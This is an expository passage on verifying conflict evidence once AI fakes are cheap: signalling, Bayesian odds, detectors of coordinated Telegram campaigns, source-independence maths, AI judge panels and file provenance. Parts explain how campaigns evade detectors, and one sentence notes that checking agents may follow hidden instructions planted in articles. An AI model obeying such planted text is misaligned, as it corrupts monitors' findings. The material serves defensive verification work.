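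Older images still helped. DW exposed the Bahrain fake partly by finding the year-old picture it was made from. But an archive can't show what a base looks like after an attack. If B posts a fake image on Monday of A's guns in the village, the monitor may be able to show that it is an altered old picture. It might still not find out for two weeks whether A has guns there, and by then A may have moved them.

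Paying for more coverage is one solution. Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reports that the shipping-data company Kpler is adding daily satellite images to find ships that disappear from AIS. A small ceasefire mission may not be able to afford daily images. Images from Europe's Sentinel satellites are free, but each pixel in the sharpest optical images is 10 metres across. That is enough to check whether a supertanker is at its reported position, but too coarse to show a field gun.

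## When deception pays and how a false output reaches a decision

A party to a conflict has little reason to fake a gun, a ship or a flag-raising unless it expects the gain to outweigh the money and effort required. Observers can therefore infer that a piece of evidence is probably genuine if it would have taken a lot of money or effort to fake and its source had little to gain from faking it.

### Why observers trust evidence that is hard to fake

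Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed this idea for diplomacy in 1970. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, explains that Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can easily send whatever it intends, from indices, which it would lose too much by faking or which are too closely tied to what it is really like. A promise to respect a ceasefire is a signal. Moving every heavy gun 50 kilometres back is closer to an index, because a government that planned to attack next week would lose a lot by moving them. Scholars now usually call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals".

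In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence applied the idea to employers, who can't observe how good applicants are until after hiring them. In his numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones 0.5, perhaps because the stronger ones find studying easier.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A stronger worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without studying. A weaker worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't study. The employer can therefore tell the two groups apart, although in this example education doesn't make anyone more productive. If education also cost weaker workers 0.5 per unit, everyone would study and the employer couldn't use the qualification to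 tell the groups apart.

So evidence that is hard to produce is trustworthy only if it is harder for a liar to produce than for an honest source. Suppose B posts a video of A's soldiers in a village that the ceasefire bars them from entering. If the soldiers are there, B needs only a phone to film them. Faking the video used to take uniforms, vehicles and people willing to act on camera, but AI video tools remove most of that extra work.

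B could still offer something riskier for a liar, such as an immediate visit by the monitor. If the soldiers are there, B loses little by agreeing to a visit, but if B invented them, the visit would expose the lie. An invitation is therefore better evidence than a second video. A refusal is harder to interpret, since B may have genuine safety concerns.

The employers in Spence's model also eventually find out how productive each worker is, and they adjust their beliefs about what a qualification means. Monitors often lack this feedback. A monitor who never reaches the village can keep trusting a kind of video long after it has stopped being reliable.

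### What a video is worth once fakes are cheap

Suppose A's soldiers are in the village on one in five comparable days, so the prior odds that they are there are 1 to 4. A video like B's appears on 80% of the days when they are there and, as long as fakes are expensive to make, on 2% of the days when they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 80/2 = 40, so the video raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

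If cheap fakes raise the 2% to 40%, the ratio drops to 2 and the odds rise only to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Over 100 days, the monitor would still receive 16 genuine videos, but the number of fakes would rise from fewer than two to 32.

A monitor who hasn't noticed the change will still be 91% sure, which is the mistake B hopes for. Once monitors notice, a fake persuades fewer people and B has less reason to make one. But this also hurts honest witnesses, because a genuine video of A's soldiers now leaves the monitor only 33% sure.

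### The sender's calculation

B can weigh the same decision from its own side. Suppose B gains 20 if observers believe the fake, loses 10 if someone exposes it, and pays 1 to make it. If *p* is the chance of exposure, and observers believe every fake that nobody exposes, B's expected gain is:

20 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* − 1 = 19 − 30*p*

This is positive while *p* is below 19/30, or about 63%, so B can still gain overall when it expects most of its fakes to fail. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

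| Situation | Expected gain | Deception pays while the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 19 − 30*p* | 63% |
| The fake costs 8, because soldiers have to stage it | 12 − 30*p* | 40% |
| Exposure carries no penalty | 19 − 20*p* | 95% |
| No penalty, and even an exposed fake creates doubt worth 5 | 19 − 15*p* | Any level |
| Exposure carries the penalty but comes after the decision | 19 − 10*p* | Any level |

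The numbers are invented, and no commander could estimate them precisely, but the comparison suggests that removing the penalty can matter more than making fakes cheaper. In practice the penalty is often close to zero. Nobody publicly identified the sender of the phantom Iranian tanker's signal, and Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Bilyi Kolodiaz even after analysts had exposed the video.

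If B only wants to create doubt, having its fakes exposed may even help it, because people who have seen many fakes are more likely to dismiss real footage. Better detection alone can't deter this kind of deception.

The last row matters most for fast tools. If a monitor publishes an accusation on Tuesday and someone exposes the fake on Friday, B has already benefited. A three-day check may be good enough for a historical database but too slow for monitoring a ceasefire.

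Suppose a commander also loses 5 for admitting that an attack failed. Faking success is then the better choice whenever 19 − 30*p* is greater than −5, which raises the limit on *p* from 63% to 80%. ISW describes this kind of pressure in the Russian army, where unrealistic deadlines contribute to false reports, flag-raisings and AI-altered footage. In June 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine counted 15 Russian deadlines since 2022 for taking all of Donetsk region, the latest at the end of 2026. To meet it, Russian forces would have had to advance about 29 square kilometres a day in that region alone, but ISW measured an average of 1.03 a day across the whole front that June.

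ISW thinks President Vladimir Putin has probably formed a false picture of his army's success as a result. If so, this is an unusually important case of false evidence reaching a decision-maker, although outsiders can only infer what Putin believes. The reports apparently went up the chain of command without the help of an AI tool.

### Adapting to a published rule

B can also tailor its evidence to how the tool works. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success. Once parents know the rule, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

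Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects cases. Contestant sees the rule and may alter a case before submitting it, at some cost. Contestant scores +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it alters a case only if that would turn a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury tries to choose the rule that will classify the original cases most accurately once Contestant has responded.

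Suppose a tool marks an event as confirmed when three outlets report it, and B can place a false story at a cost of 0.5 per outlet. Three stories cost 1.5, so B gains by inventing a shelling. If the tool requires four outlets, the cost rises to 2 and B gains nothing, but a real shelling that only three outlets covered would go unconfirmed.

Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", since the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the results. B can work out the rule this way for any monitoring service that publishes records quickly.

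The researchers tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates of how much each change would hurt them were only roughly right. The approach relies on the fact that some changes hurt the spammer. A message meant to spread a link to malware, for example, is useless without the link. Monitoring tools could likewise give more weight to evidence that B can't easily change, such as a radar image of a ship. But the designers would have to keep revising their estimates of how hard evidence is to fake, because a rule based on how hard it was to fake a video in 2023 would give videos far too much weight in 2026.

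### Bettors with a stake in the evidence

People outside a conflict can also profit from a false report. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket, a site where users bet on world events, had nearly 100 active bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza (2025). The most popular, on whether there would be a ceasefire by the end of the year, had drawn $44 million.

One Polymarket bet was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Polymarket relied on ISW's map to settle it. According to a copy of the rules on Struct, the answer was "Yes" if the map shaded any part of one intersection red by 11:59 pm Eastern Time that day, even if Russia later lost the intersection. A bettor therefore needs a false map to last only until the bet pays out, which is the case in the last row of the table.

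That night someone added a false Russian advance to the map. ISW confirmed two days later that an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" had appeared on the night of 15–16 November and that staff had removed it before normal work began on the 16th. Its statement didn't mention betting, but 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the edit coincided with the resolution of the bet. The article gives a time of just before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, which was early morning in Washington. That doesn't match ISW's timing, which fits the midnight deadline better.

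Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, the fullest account, reports that users had put $1.3 million into the market and that some winners made a profit of up to 33,000%. A return that high implies that the market had given "Yes" a chance of only about 0.3%. On 18 November ISW removed one researcher's name from its maps and website. One unnamed source said ISW had fired the researcher, but ISW did not confirm this.

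The false edit and the payout are well established, but no public evidence shows that the person who made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had, so the motive is unproven. Bettors also pointed to an earlier ISW map that showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk when rival maps didn't, but this is much weaker evidence because honest mapmakers often disagree about contested ground.

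ISW has since added notes that show when edits are under way and when the day's map is final. A betting site or an automated tool could avoid some errors by waiting for the final version. ISW told 404 Media that it strongly objects to people using its maps to settle bets.

In March 2026, bettors tried to change the evidence itself. Fabian had reported for the Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. According to his account, *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026), more than $14 million had been bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. An intercepted missile didn't count under the rules, so people who had bet "No" wanted him to write that only fragments had landed.

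At first they sent polite requests for a correction. Then a fabricated screenshot on X appeared to show Fabian confirming that Israel had intercepted the missile. An acquaintance of another journalist offered that journalist a share of the winnings in return for persuading Fabian. Finally, a man threatened Fabian's life and family, and said the report would cost the bettors $900,000.

Fabian left the report unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. But the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that the threats had frightened him enough that he at least considered revising the report.

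If the journalist had given in, any event database that relied on his article would have recorded an interception instead of an impact. A monitor who distrusts only the warring parties would have had no reason to suspect the change, because an independent journalist would have made it and neither Israel nor Iran had asked for it. Bettors may also favour either side, depending on which outcome they have backed.

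### From a record to a briefing

Suppose B's video gets past the tool and A's supposed violation becomes an event record. Each step from the news report to the briefing removes some of the doubt, though nobody along the way lies. B's news agency wrote that "footage appears to show" A's soldiers, but the event record gives only the actor, place and date. An alert sent within the hour mentions a rise in violations, and by evening a line in a briefing says that A is breaking the ceasefire more often.

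People may also trust the result more because a machine produced it, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead an analyst to accept a false alert, or to overlook a real shelling because no alert appeared.

In the terrorism study by Gu and colleagues, experts who saw a language model's suggested entries chose those entries only slightly more often than experts who hadn't seen the suggestions. This small average difference is reassuring, although experts may have deferred more to the model on difficult entries.

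The result probably doesn't apply to people who receive briefings, because Gu's experts were trained coders who had the source text. An ambassador who reads that violations are up by half has no text to compare with the claim, and usually no time to ask for it. A briefing could at least keep the original attribution ("according to B's news agency") and give the number of new violations that are supported only by B's material.

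Repeated false alarms can cause the opposite problem. An analyst who has investigated five fake videos may ignore the sixth even if it is real, which would help whichever side plans to break the ceasefire next.

### In a mediator's hands

In *Forum*, a collection of essays by researchers and practitioners, Hirblinger, Wählisch and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that more data will make a peace process more certain. Digital tools can show mediators places that no observer can reach, but they also give the parties new ways to fabricate information. Martin Wählisch, drawing on his experience at the United Nations' political affairs department, says that useful analysis depends on separating data about real events from fabricated data. The department introduced Sparrow, a social media reporting tool, and its work with such tools includes identifying coordinated inauthentic accounts.

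The essays rely on experience and argument, and don't measure how often false data changes a mediator's decision. But they help explain why the damage could last. A ceasefire monitor's findings have influence only while the parties accept its authority to make them, and the parties often try to undermine that authority. If the monitor blames party A because of a video that party B faked, A has a good reason to reject the next finding, even if it's correct.

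Ignoring the video is also risky. In the same collection, Valerie Sticher and Aly Verjee argue that when technology reveals violations and outside powers do nothing, the parties become less sure what behaviour is acceptable. So if a mediator suspects the video is fake but can't prove it, acting on it may punish A for something that didn't happen, while ignoring it may look like permission if the soldiers were really there.

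Mediators also use AI to consult the public. The UN held large online consultations in Yemen in 2020, using AI to help analyse what people wrote, and ran similar dialogues in Libya. Organised supporters of one side could try to make a concession look unpopular by flooding a consultation with responses, as fake accounts have flooded Telegram comments. Hirblinger and colleagues don't report that this happened in either country.

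A peace agreement could in principle add the penalty missing from B's calculation. The Global Observatory lists agreements in Kenya, South Sudan, Libya and Ethiopia that restrict hostile propaganda or hate speech, or call for responsible media behaviour, but nobody has systematically monitored whether these clauses work. The Global Observatory also mentions a proposal for social media clauses under which the two sides would track incidents and verify them jointly. If both sides kept taking part, joint verification would make it harder for B to benefit from a fake before A could answer it.

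### When doubt is enough to stop an aid convoy

How sure someone needs to be depends on the decision. A mediator might want to be 90% sure before publicly accusing A. The video would have met that standard when fakes were expensive (91%), but falls well short once they are cheap (33%).

An aid agency deciding whether to send a convoy to the village has reason to act on much less. Suppose that sending the convoy into a village with A's soldiers in it would do three times as much harm as holding it back for nothing. The agency should hold the convoy if:

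3 × *q* > 1 − *q*

Here *q* is the probability that the soldiers are there, and the condition holds when *q* is above 25%. Before the video, *q* is 20% and the convoy leaves. After it, *q* is 33% and the convoy stays, even though the agency correctly concludes that the video is probably fake. If B wanted to keep food out of the village, the video has succeeded.

Early warning has the same weakness. A missed massacre is much worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense to respond even when the probability of one is low. Prepared routines help peacekeepers respond faster, but they make it easier for a false alert to set off a response before anyone has checked it.

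B does best by faking videos only some of the time. If fake videos appeared on more than 60% of the days without soldiers, the likelihood ratio would fall below 80/60, a new video would no longer raise the probability above 25%, and the agency should send the convoy anyway. The agency can choose a response that is easy to reverse, such as holding the convoy for a few hours while someone phones people in the village.

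## Checking sources and whether they are independent

A phone call to the village helps the aid agency only if the person who answers saw events firsthand. Someone who has only watched B's video may repeat its claim in good faith, leaving the agency with one source when it thinks it has two. Anyone checking a report therefore has to ask how reliable each source is and where it got its information.

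### Tracing five articles to their origin

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a guide to online investigations of war crimes and human rights abuses, written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It tells investigators to assess the source, the file and the content separately, then compare the results. A monitor could do this with the five articles that accuse A of shelling the village.

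The monitor first follows links and credits backwards. Suppose four of the articles cite the local news site, and the site cites a post on Telegram. OHCHR advises calling such a post the "first copy found online", because someone may have shared the story in a private chat before posting it. All five articles depend on that one post, and possibly on an earlier private message. The monitor should save the post immediately, since its author may delete it before anyone finishes checking it.

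Next, the monitor needs to know whether the author could have seen the shelling. The author's other posts may show where they were that day. An author in the capital could be passing on a real witness's account, but the monitor would then need to find the witness. A claim that A is "shelling civilians again" is too vague to test, but if the author writes that shells hit the school at 14:10, the monitor can look for damage in pictures of the school and estimate the time from the shadows.

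The guide also recommends checking a source's past accuracy, affiliations and funding. If the source of the post is linked to B, a second account linked to B would add little support, although the link doesn't make the post false.

These steps can expose false corroboration, but real corroboration requires a source that didn't rely on the Telegram post, ideally one that would prefer the story to be untrue. Suppose A admits to 30% of the shellings it carries out, and wrongly admits to one on 0.5% of quiet days because of confusion in its own ranks. An admission is then 60 times as likely after a shelling as on a quiet day, so it raises the probability of a shelling from 20% to 94%. If A denies every shelling it doesn't admit, its denial lowers the probability only from 20% to 15%, because A would usually deny a real shelling too.

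### How ACLED handles partisan sources

ACLED records too many events to investigate each one like this, so it does much of its checking in advance, when it chooses its sources. ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023) describes how researchers build a list of sources for each country with advice from local partners and experts, and note what each source covers and which way it leans. They use selected social media accounts and don't collect posts in bulk. ACLED argues that adding sources doesn't necessarily make data more reliable, because ten outlets with the same bias only reproduce that bias on a larger scale.

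It does use reports from armed groups, which may be the only regular source on small clashes in remote areas. Researchers judge a group's credibility separately for each region. For example, they include Telegram reports about Islamic State in Iraq but not in Burkina Faso, where the group has a limited presence. If a group reports a large or unusual event, researchers look for other sources, since others should have noticed it too. They treat death tolls from armed groups as less reliable and record that doubt. When accounts conflict, they prefer local sources, reputable human rights organisations and the UN.

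The rule about large events makes sense because more than one source would normally notice a massacre, while only one might notice three shells landing in a field. But the rule gives less protection against a long series of invented small incidents. A monitor can partly deal with this by publishing two totals, one with and one without the incidents that only B reported.

ACLED's *How is information collected?* (2023) states that its researchers compare reports where possible but "do not independently verify events", although local partners often do. An ACLED record therefore means trained staff found the reports credible, which is weaker evidence than a site visit would provide. ACLED's data also has a column for how close an event's sources were to it, on a seven-level scale from local partner to international media. This column lists at most two levels and doesn't show whether one source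 copied another. An event marked "Subnational-National" could come from a local newspaper and a national one that reprinted its story.

### Software that finds copies and coordination

A person can trace a few articles by hand, but tracing thousands requires software. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes the usual approach, which connects two accounts when they do the same thing within a set time, such as posting the same link or hashtag. Repeated matches strengthen the connection, and tightly connected groups are suspected of coordinating. Keeping a separate network for each kind of match can reveal groups that a single merged network would hide.

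In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how well such methods work when AI writes the posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Iran-Israel conflicts in 2025. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, so they knew which channels a detector should find. To hide the campaigns, they also had an AI model write ordinary posts for these channels.

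The table shows each detector's score, which is the chance that it ranks a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it finds | Campaign it finds less well |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Posts reworded by AI: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no useful signal |
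| Posting in the same two-minute periods | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Very similar words within six hours | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Posts with vague claims and no such names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Very similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts per channel a day: 1.00 | One vague post per channel a day: 0.87–0.94 |

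The search for identical text failed when campaigns used AI to reword their messages, and the campaigns could evade the link and timing checks with as little effort. The last detector did much better, and it found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as those in one language.

Its scores of 0.87 to 0.94 against quiet campaigns are less useful than they look. When each channel made one campaign post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. In the harder version, where each channel also kept its own style, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones, the analyst would get about eight correct flags and 32 false ones.

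The errors also affected some sides more than others. In that test the detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compares words had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war, though that was only five of eight. A monitoring service that deleted every flagged channel could therefore unintentionally silence one side more than the other.

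Many of the false alarms were channels that relay the same news agencies. A monitor who wants to count witnesses should still group these channels, even though they weren't part of a campaign, because they add no new witnesses. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and viral trends can also make people act alike without any plan. Grouping similar posts is safer than deleting them or accusing their authors, but it can discard genuine corroboration, because two people who really saw the same shelling will write posts with similar meanings.

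Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, explain that sources with many errors in common are unlikely to be independent. Suppose two articles both give a village's population as 412 when it is 421. If an independent reporter would make that mistake once in 200 articles and a copyist would repeat it 80% of the time, the match is 160 times as likely if one article was copied from the other. AI rewording usually leaves such details in place. But both reporters may have taken the number from the same outdated web page and still have reported the shelling independently. The method also fails when the copied article is accurate, because there are no mistakes to share.

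Detectors may perform worse against real campaigns than they did in the Telegram test. The invented channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their timing and language to resemble genuine communities. Wider use of AI could also make detection harder. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated network where AI wrote all the posts, the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are, and the best detector scored only about 0.6.

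### What five linked reports are worth

Suppose the monitor finds that the five articles are closely linked but can't work out exactly who copied whom. Survey statisticians have a rule for a similar problem, because people from the same household or street often give similar answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to AI systems:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

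Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The rule comes from averaging measurements, which divides their variance, a measure of scatter, by *n* if their errors are unrelated. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides it by the smaller effective number.

For five reports with a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is 5 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.09. The monitor can then multiply the prior odds by 3 to the power of 1.09 instead of 3 to the power of 5:

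new odds = 1/4 × 3¹·⁰⁹ ≈ 0.83

That is a probability of about 45%, compared with 43% for a single report.

| Correlation between the five reports | Effective number | Probability that A shelled the village |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |

More copies barely help. With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand articles count as 1.11 independent reports and give a probability of 46%. The effective number of independent reports cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however many sources there are. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

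The 45% is an approximation, because the rule describes averages of measurements and the monitor applies it to yes-or-no reports. If the outlets all follow one source on 90% of days and work independently on the other 10%, the correlation is still 0.9, but a direct calculation gives 43%. The difference hardly matters compared with the 98.4% that the monitor would get by ignoring the links between outlets.

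Choosing the correlation is harder. Measuring it requires a record of each outlet's past errors, which new outlets don't have. B's outlets could also disagree on minor stories for months and then publish the same lie, so a low correlation in the past doesn't guarantee independence today. A monitor who is unsure can try several values and see whether the decision changes.

### Combining death tolls

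Robust aggregation means combining estimates so that a minority of bad ones can't change the result much. Suppose three independent sources estimate 4, 5 and 6 deaths in the village, and seven outlets working for B all estimate 40.

Suppose a monitor collects ten estimates, of which three are 4, 5 and 6 and the other seven are planted estimates of 40. The average is 29.5. The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is normally less affected by extreme numbers than the average, but here it is 40 because most of the estimates are planted. If the monitor recognises that the seven come from one source and counts them once, the list becomes 4, 5, 6 and 40. The median then falls to 5.5, but the average is still 13.75.

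This works only if the monitor groups the sources correctly. If it counted B's outlets as three separate sources, the list would be 4, 5, 6, 40, 40 and 40, and the median would be 23, a figure that no source reported.

A low median can also be wrong. The seven outlets might all be quoting a rescue worker who found a cellar full of bodies that the other sources didn't know about. The monitor should report that three sources give 4 to 6 deaths and one gives 40, and then try to reach the rescue worker.

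### Learning which sources to trust

Software can also estimate each source's reliability from its record. Most of the methods that Li and colleagues survey start by trusting every source equally. The software picks the best-supported answer to each question, gives more weight to sources that agreed with those answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This can work well when most sources are honest and independent, and a source that is usually right can then outweigh several that are often wrong.

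Software that weights each outlet's vote by how often it has agreed with the winning account fails when a majority of outlets collude. Suppose three honest outlets reported ten past incidents correctly, while seven outlets controlled by party B told the truth about six and the same lie about the other four. All votes count equally at first, so B's outlets win every vote. The software gives them a perfect score and gives the honest outlets 6 out of 10. In the next round, B's outlets have a combined weight of 7 and the honest ones have 1.8, so further rounds won't correct the mistake.

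A monitor can use a trusted reference set, a few incidents it has checked directly, to help weigh its sources. Suppose staff visited five of the ten sites, including two that B had lied about. The three honest outlets were right about all five sites, and B's seven outlets were right about only three. If the monitor weights each outlet by that accuracy, B's outlets still outweigh the honest ones by 4.2 to 3. If it also counts B's outlets as one source, their combined weight falls to 0.6 and the honest outlets outweigh them.

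*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains why an outside check is needed when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters can form a group that looks as consistent as the honest one but gives different answers, and the ratings alone don't show which group is right. The paper proposes sorting raters into large groups that agree among themselves, then checking each group against a few items that the manager has rated personally. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

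The proof assumes that the manager can choose items at random, but a ceasefire monitor can visit only some villages. B could tell the truth about those villages and lie about the rest. B's news agency could also build a good record on road closures and use it to make a false report of shelling more credible. Some methods that Li and colleagues describe partly address this second problem by scoring each source separately on different subjects.

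On Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, users rate notes attached to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested a score for raters' quality by corrupting the ratings of up to 100,000 of about 173,000 active users. The corrupted users voted at random, always approved or followed their ideology, but they didn't coordinate. The score ranked honest users above corrupted ones at least 95% of the time.

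In a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), raters who misjudged notes indiscriminately did severe damage. Coordinated raters, who misjudged only the kind of note they wanted to suppress, had to make up a larger share of raters before the system failed. At about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note of that kind but left other notes unaffected. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) also found in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated accounts could fabricate agreement between apparently opposed raters, and X has since added countermeasures. The two studies used different algorithms and measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

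Monitors who look for agreement between pro-A and pro-B outlets should therefore check who controls those outlets as well as what they usually publish.

### What strict checking costs

Requiring two independent sources makes an accusation more reliable but excludes many true reports. In the ceasefire example, each local outlet reports 60% of real shellings, so two independent outlets both report only 36% of them. On quiet days, both publish a false report only 4% of the time. When both report a shelling, the probability that it happened is 69%, but a rule that requires both reports would miss 64 of every 100 shellings, and all shellings in a village with only one outlet.

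Checking also takes time. ACLED's *Data Update* (2025) describes reports from a Nigerian partner that covered late November 2024 to mid-February 2025 but entered the dataset only on 19 May. They added 50 events and 328 deaths, mostly from armed clashes in Borno state. Anyone who used the data in March would have missed those events. The reports were a backlog, so the delay doesn't show how long verification itself takes.

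A small ceasefire mission can't review sources on ACLED's scale, but it can check only the reports that could change a decision. An aid agency that holds its convoys whenever the chance of shelling is above 25% doesn't need to know whether the five articles are copies, because the chance is above 25% either way (45% if they are copies, 98.4% if they are independent). A mediator who wants to be 90% sure before accusing A does need to know, because only the higher figure meets that standard.

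Strict lists of approved sources often leave out the people closest to the violence. Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, interviewed journalists who said they hear about many more attacks than their outlets publish. One recalled that ten Iraqi deaths during the Iraq War weren't enough for a story in the New York Times. The researchers also followed the Associated Press's coverage plans for a month. Of 65 planned reports on protests and similar events, 25 involved only pictures or video, so a tool that analyses only written articles would have missed them.

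The team paid journalists in conflict areas to record every incident they heard about, which added events missing from existing datasets. But Shaver and colleagues cite research on local media that omit violence against women or ethnic minorities, and they note that threats can also discourage reporting.

Monitors need a way to accept sources with no track record, such as a resident who opens an account on the day of a shelling. ACLED regularly adds new sources and goes back through their earlier reports so that adding them doesn't look like a sudden rise in violence. Some of its partners, including in Syria and Somalia, have to remain anonymous because publishing their names could put people in danger. As a result, outsiders can't check whether two anonymous partners relied on the same witness.

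Even a trusted outlet can make mistakes. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, CNN gave the number of cases in China, 4,610, as the death toll, while another part of the same page gave 106 deaths. The GDELT Project's *Discerning Certainty Amidst Chaos* reports that CNN corrected the error after about 15 minutes. A list of approved websites wouldn't have stopped a tool from recording the wrong number before the correction, but comparing the figure with other sources might have.

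A party can also take over an outlet that people already trust. ACLED notes that a new government may force established sources to stop work, in which case ACLED looks for replacements. A takeover may be harder to notice if the outlet keeps publishing. Suppose the outlet was right about 95 of 100 past incidents and then lies about three of the next five. Its overall accuracy is still about 92%. A score based on only the last ten incidents would probably fall to about 70%, which would alert the monitor. Scores based on so few incidents are noisier, though, so a monitor should also keep track of changes in ownership and editors.

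### AI agents as checkers

An AI agent could do much of the tracing by following links, comparing publication times and looking for shared errors. Direct tests of how well agents do this with conflict reports are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from AI judges, models that assess a text or answer and give a verdict.

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

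Weighting the better models more heavily barely helped. Across four datasets, standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when given the correct answers. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind those available in late 2026. But on three datasets, the effective number of independent judges stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 while the panel's accuracy ranged from 72% to 89%, so better accuracy alone may not make models independent.

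Judges on other AI panels also shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Judges from the same model family shared more errors than those from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another version of the same model. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges. At those correlations, a panel can be worth at most 1.4 to 2 independent judges, however many similar judges are added.

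If three agents all decide that the five articles are independent, a monitor shouldn't count that as three separate checks, because the agents may have overlooked the same missing credit or trusted the same planted page. They can also mistake repeated text for confirmation or follow a hidden instruction in one of the articles. It is safer to ask an agent for the trail it followed, with a link and a time for each step, than for a verdict alone. A person can then open the Telegram post and check whether the articles came from it.

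## Checking where a file came from and whether it was altered

Suppose the trail from the five articles ends at a Telegram post with a video of shells hitting the village. The post identifies the file the story depends on, but not who filmed it, when, or whether anyone has changed it since. Provenance is the record of where a file or claim came from and how it has been handled and altered. If the camera and everyone who handled the file kept such a record, software can check much of it in seconds.

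### From the camera to the archive

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one pixel gives a completely different code. If the monitor calculates the hash on the day it saves the video, anyone can repeat the calculation later and confirm that the archived copy hasn't changed. The monitor has to keep the hash somewhere safe, because someone who can alter both the file and the hash will leave no trace. Hashes can also differ without any tampering. Many platforms compress videos, so a downloaded copy has a different hash from the original on the witness's phone.

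For a trusted time stamp, the phone sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) explains that the stamp proves the data existed by that time. If the ceasefire began on 1 June, a stamp from 3 June therefore can't rule out that B filmed the shelling in May. Ruling that out also requires an earliest possible time for the recording, which some newer cameras provide.

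A device signature links the file to a camera. The camera signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who alters the file can't produce a valid new signature without the secret key.

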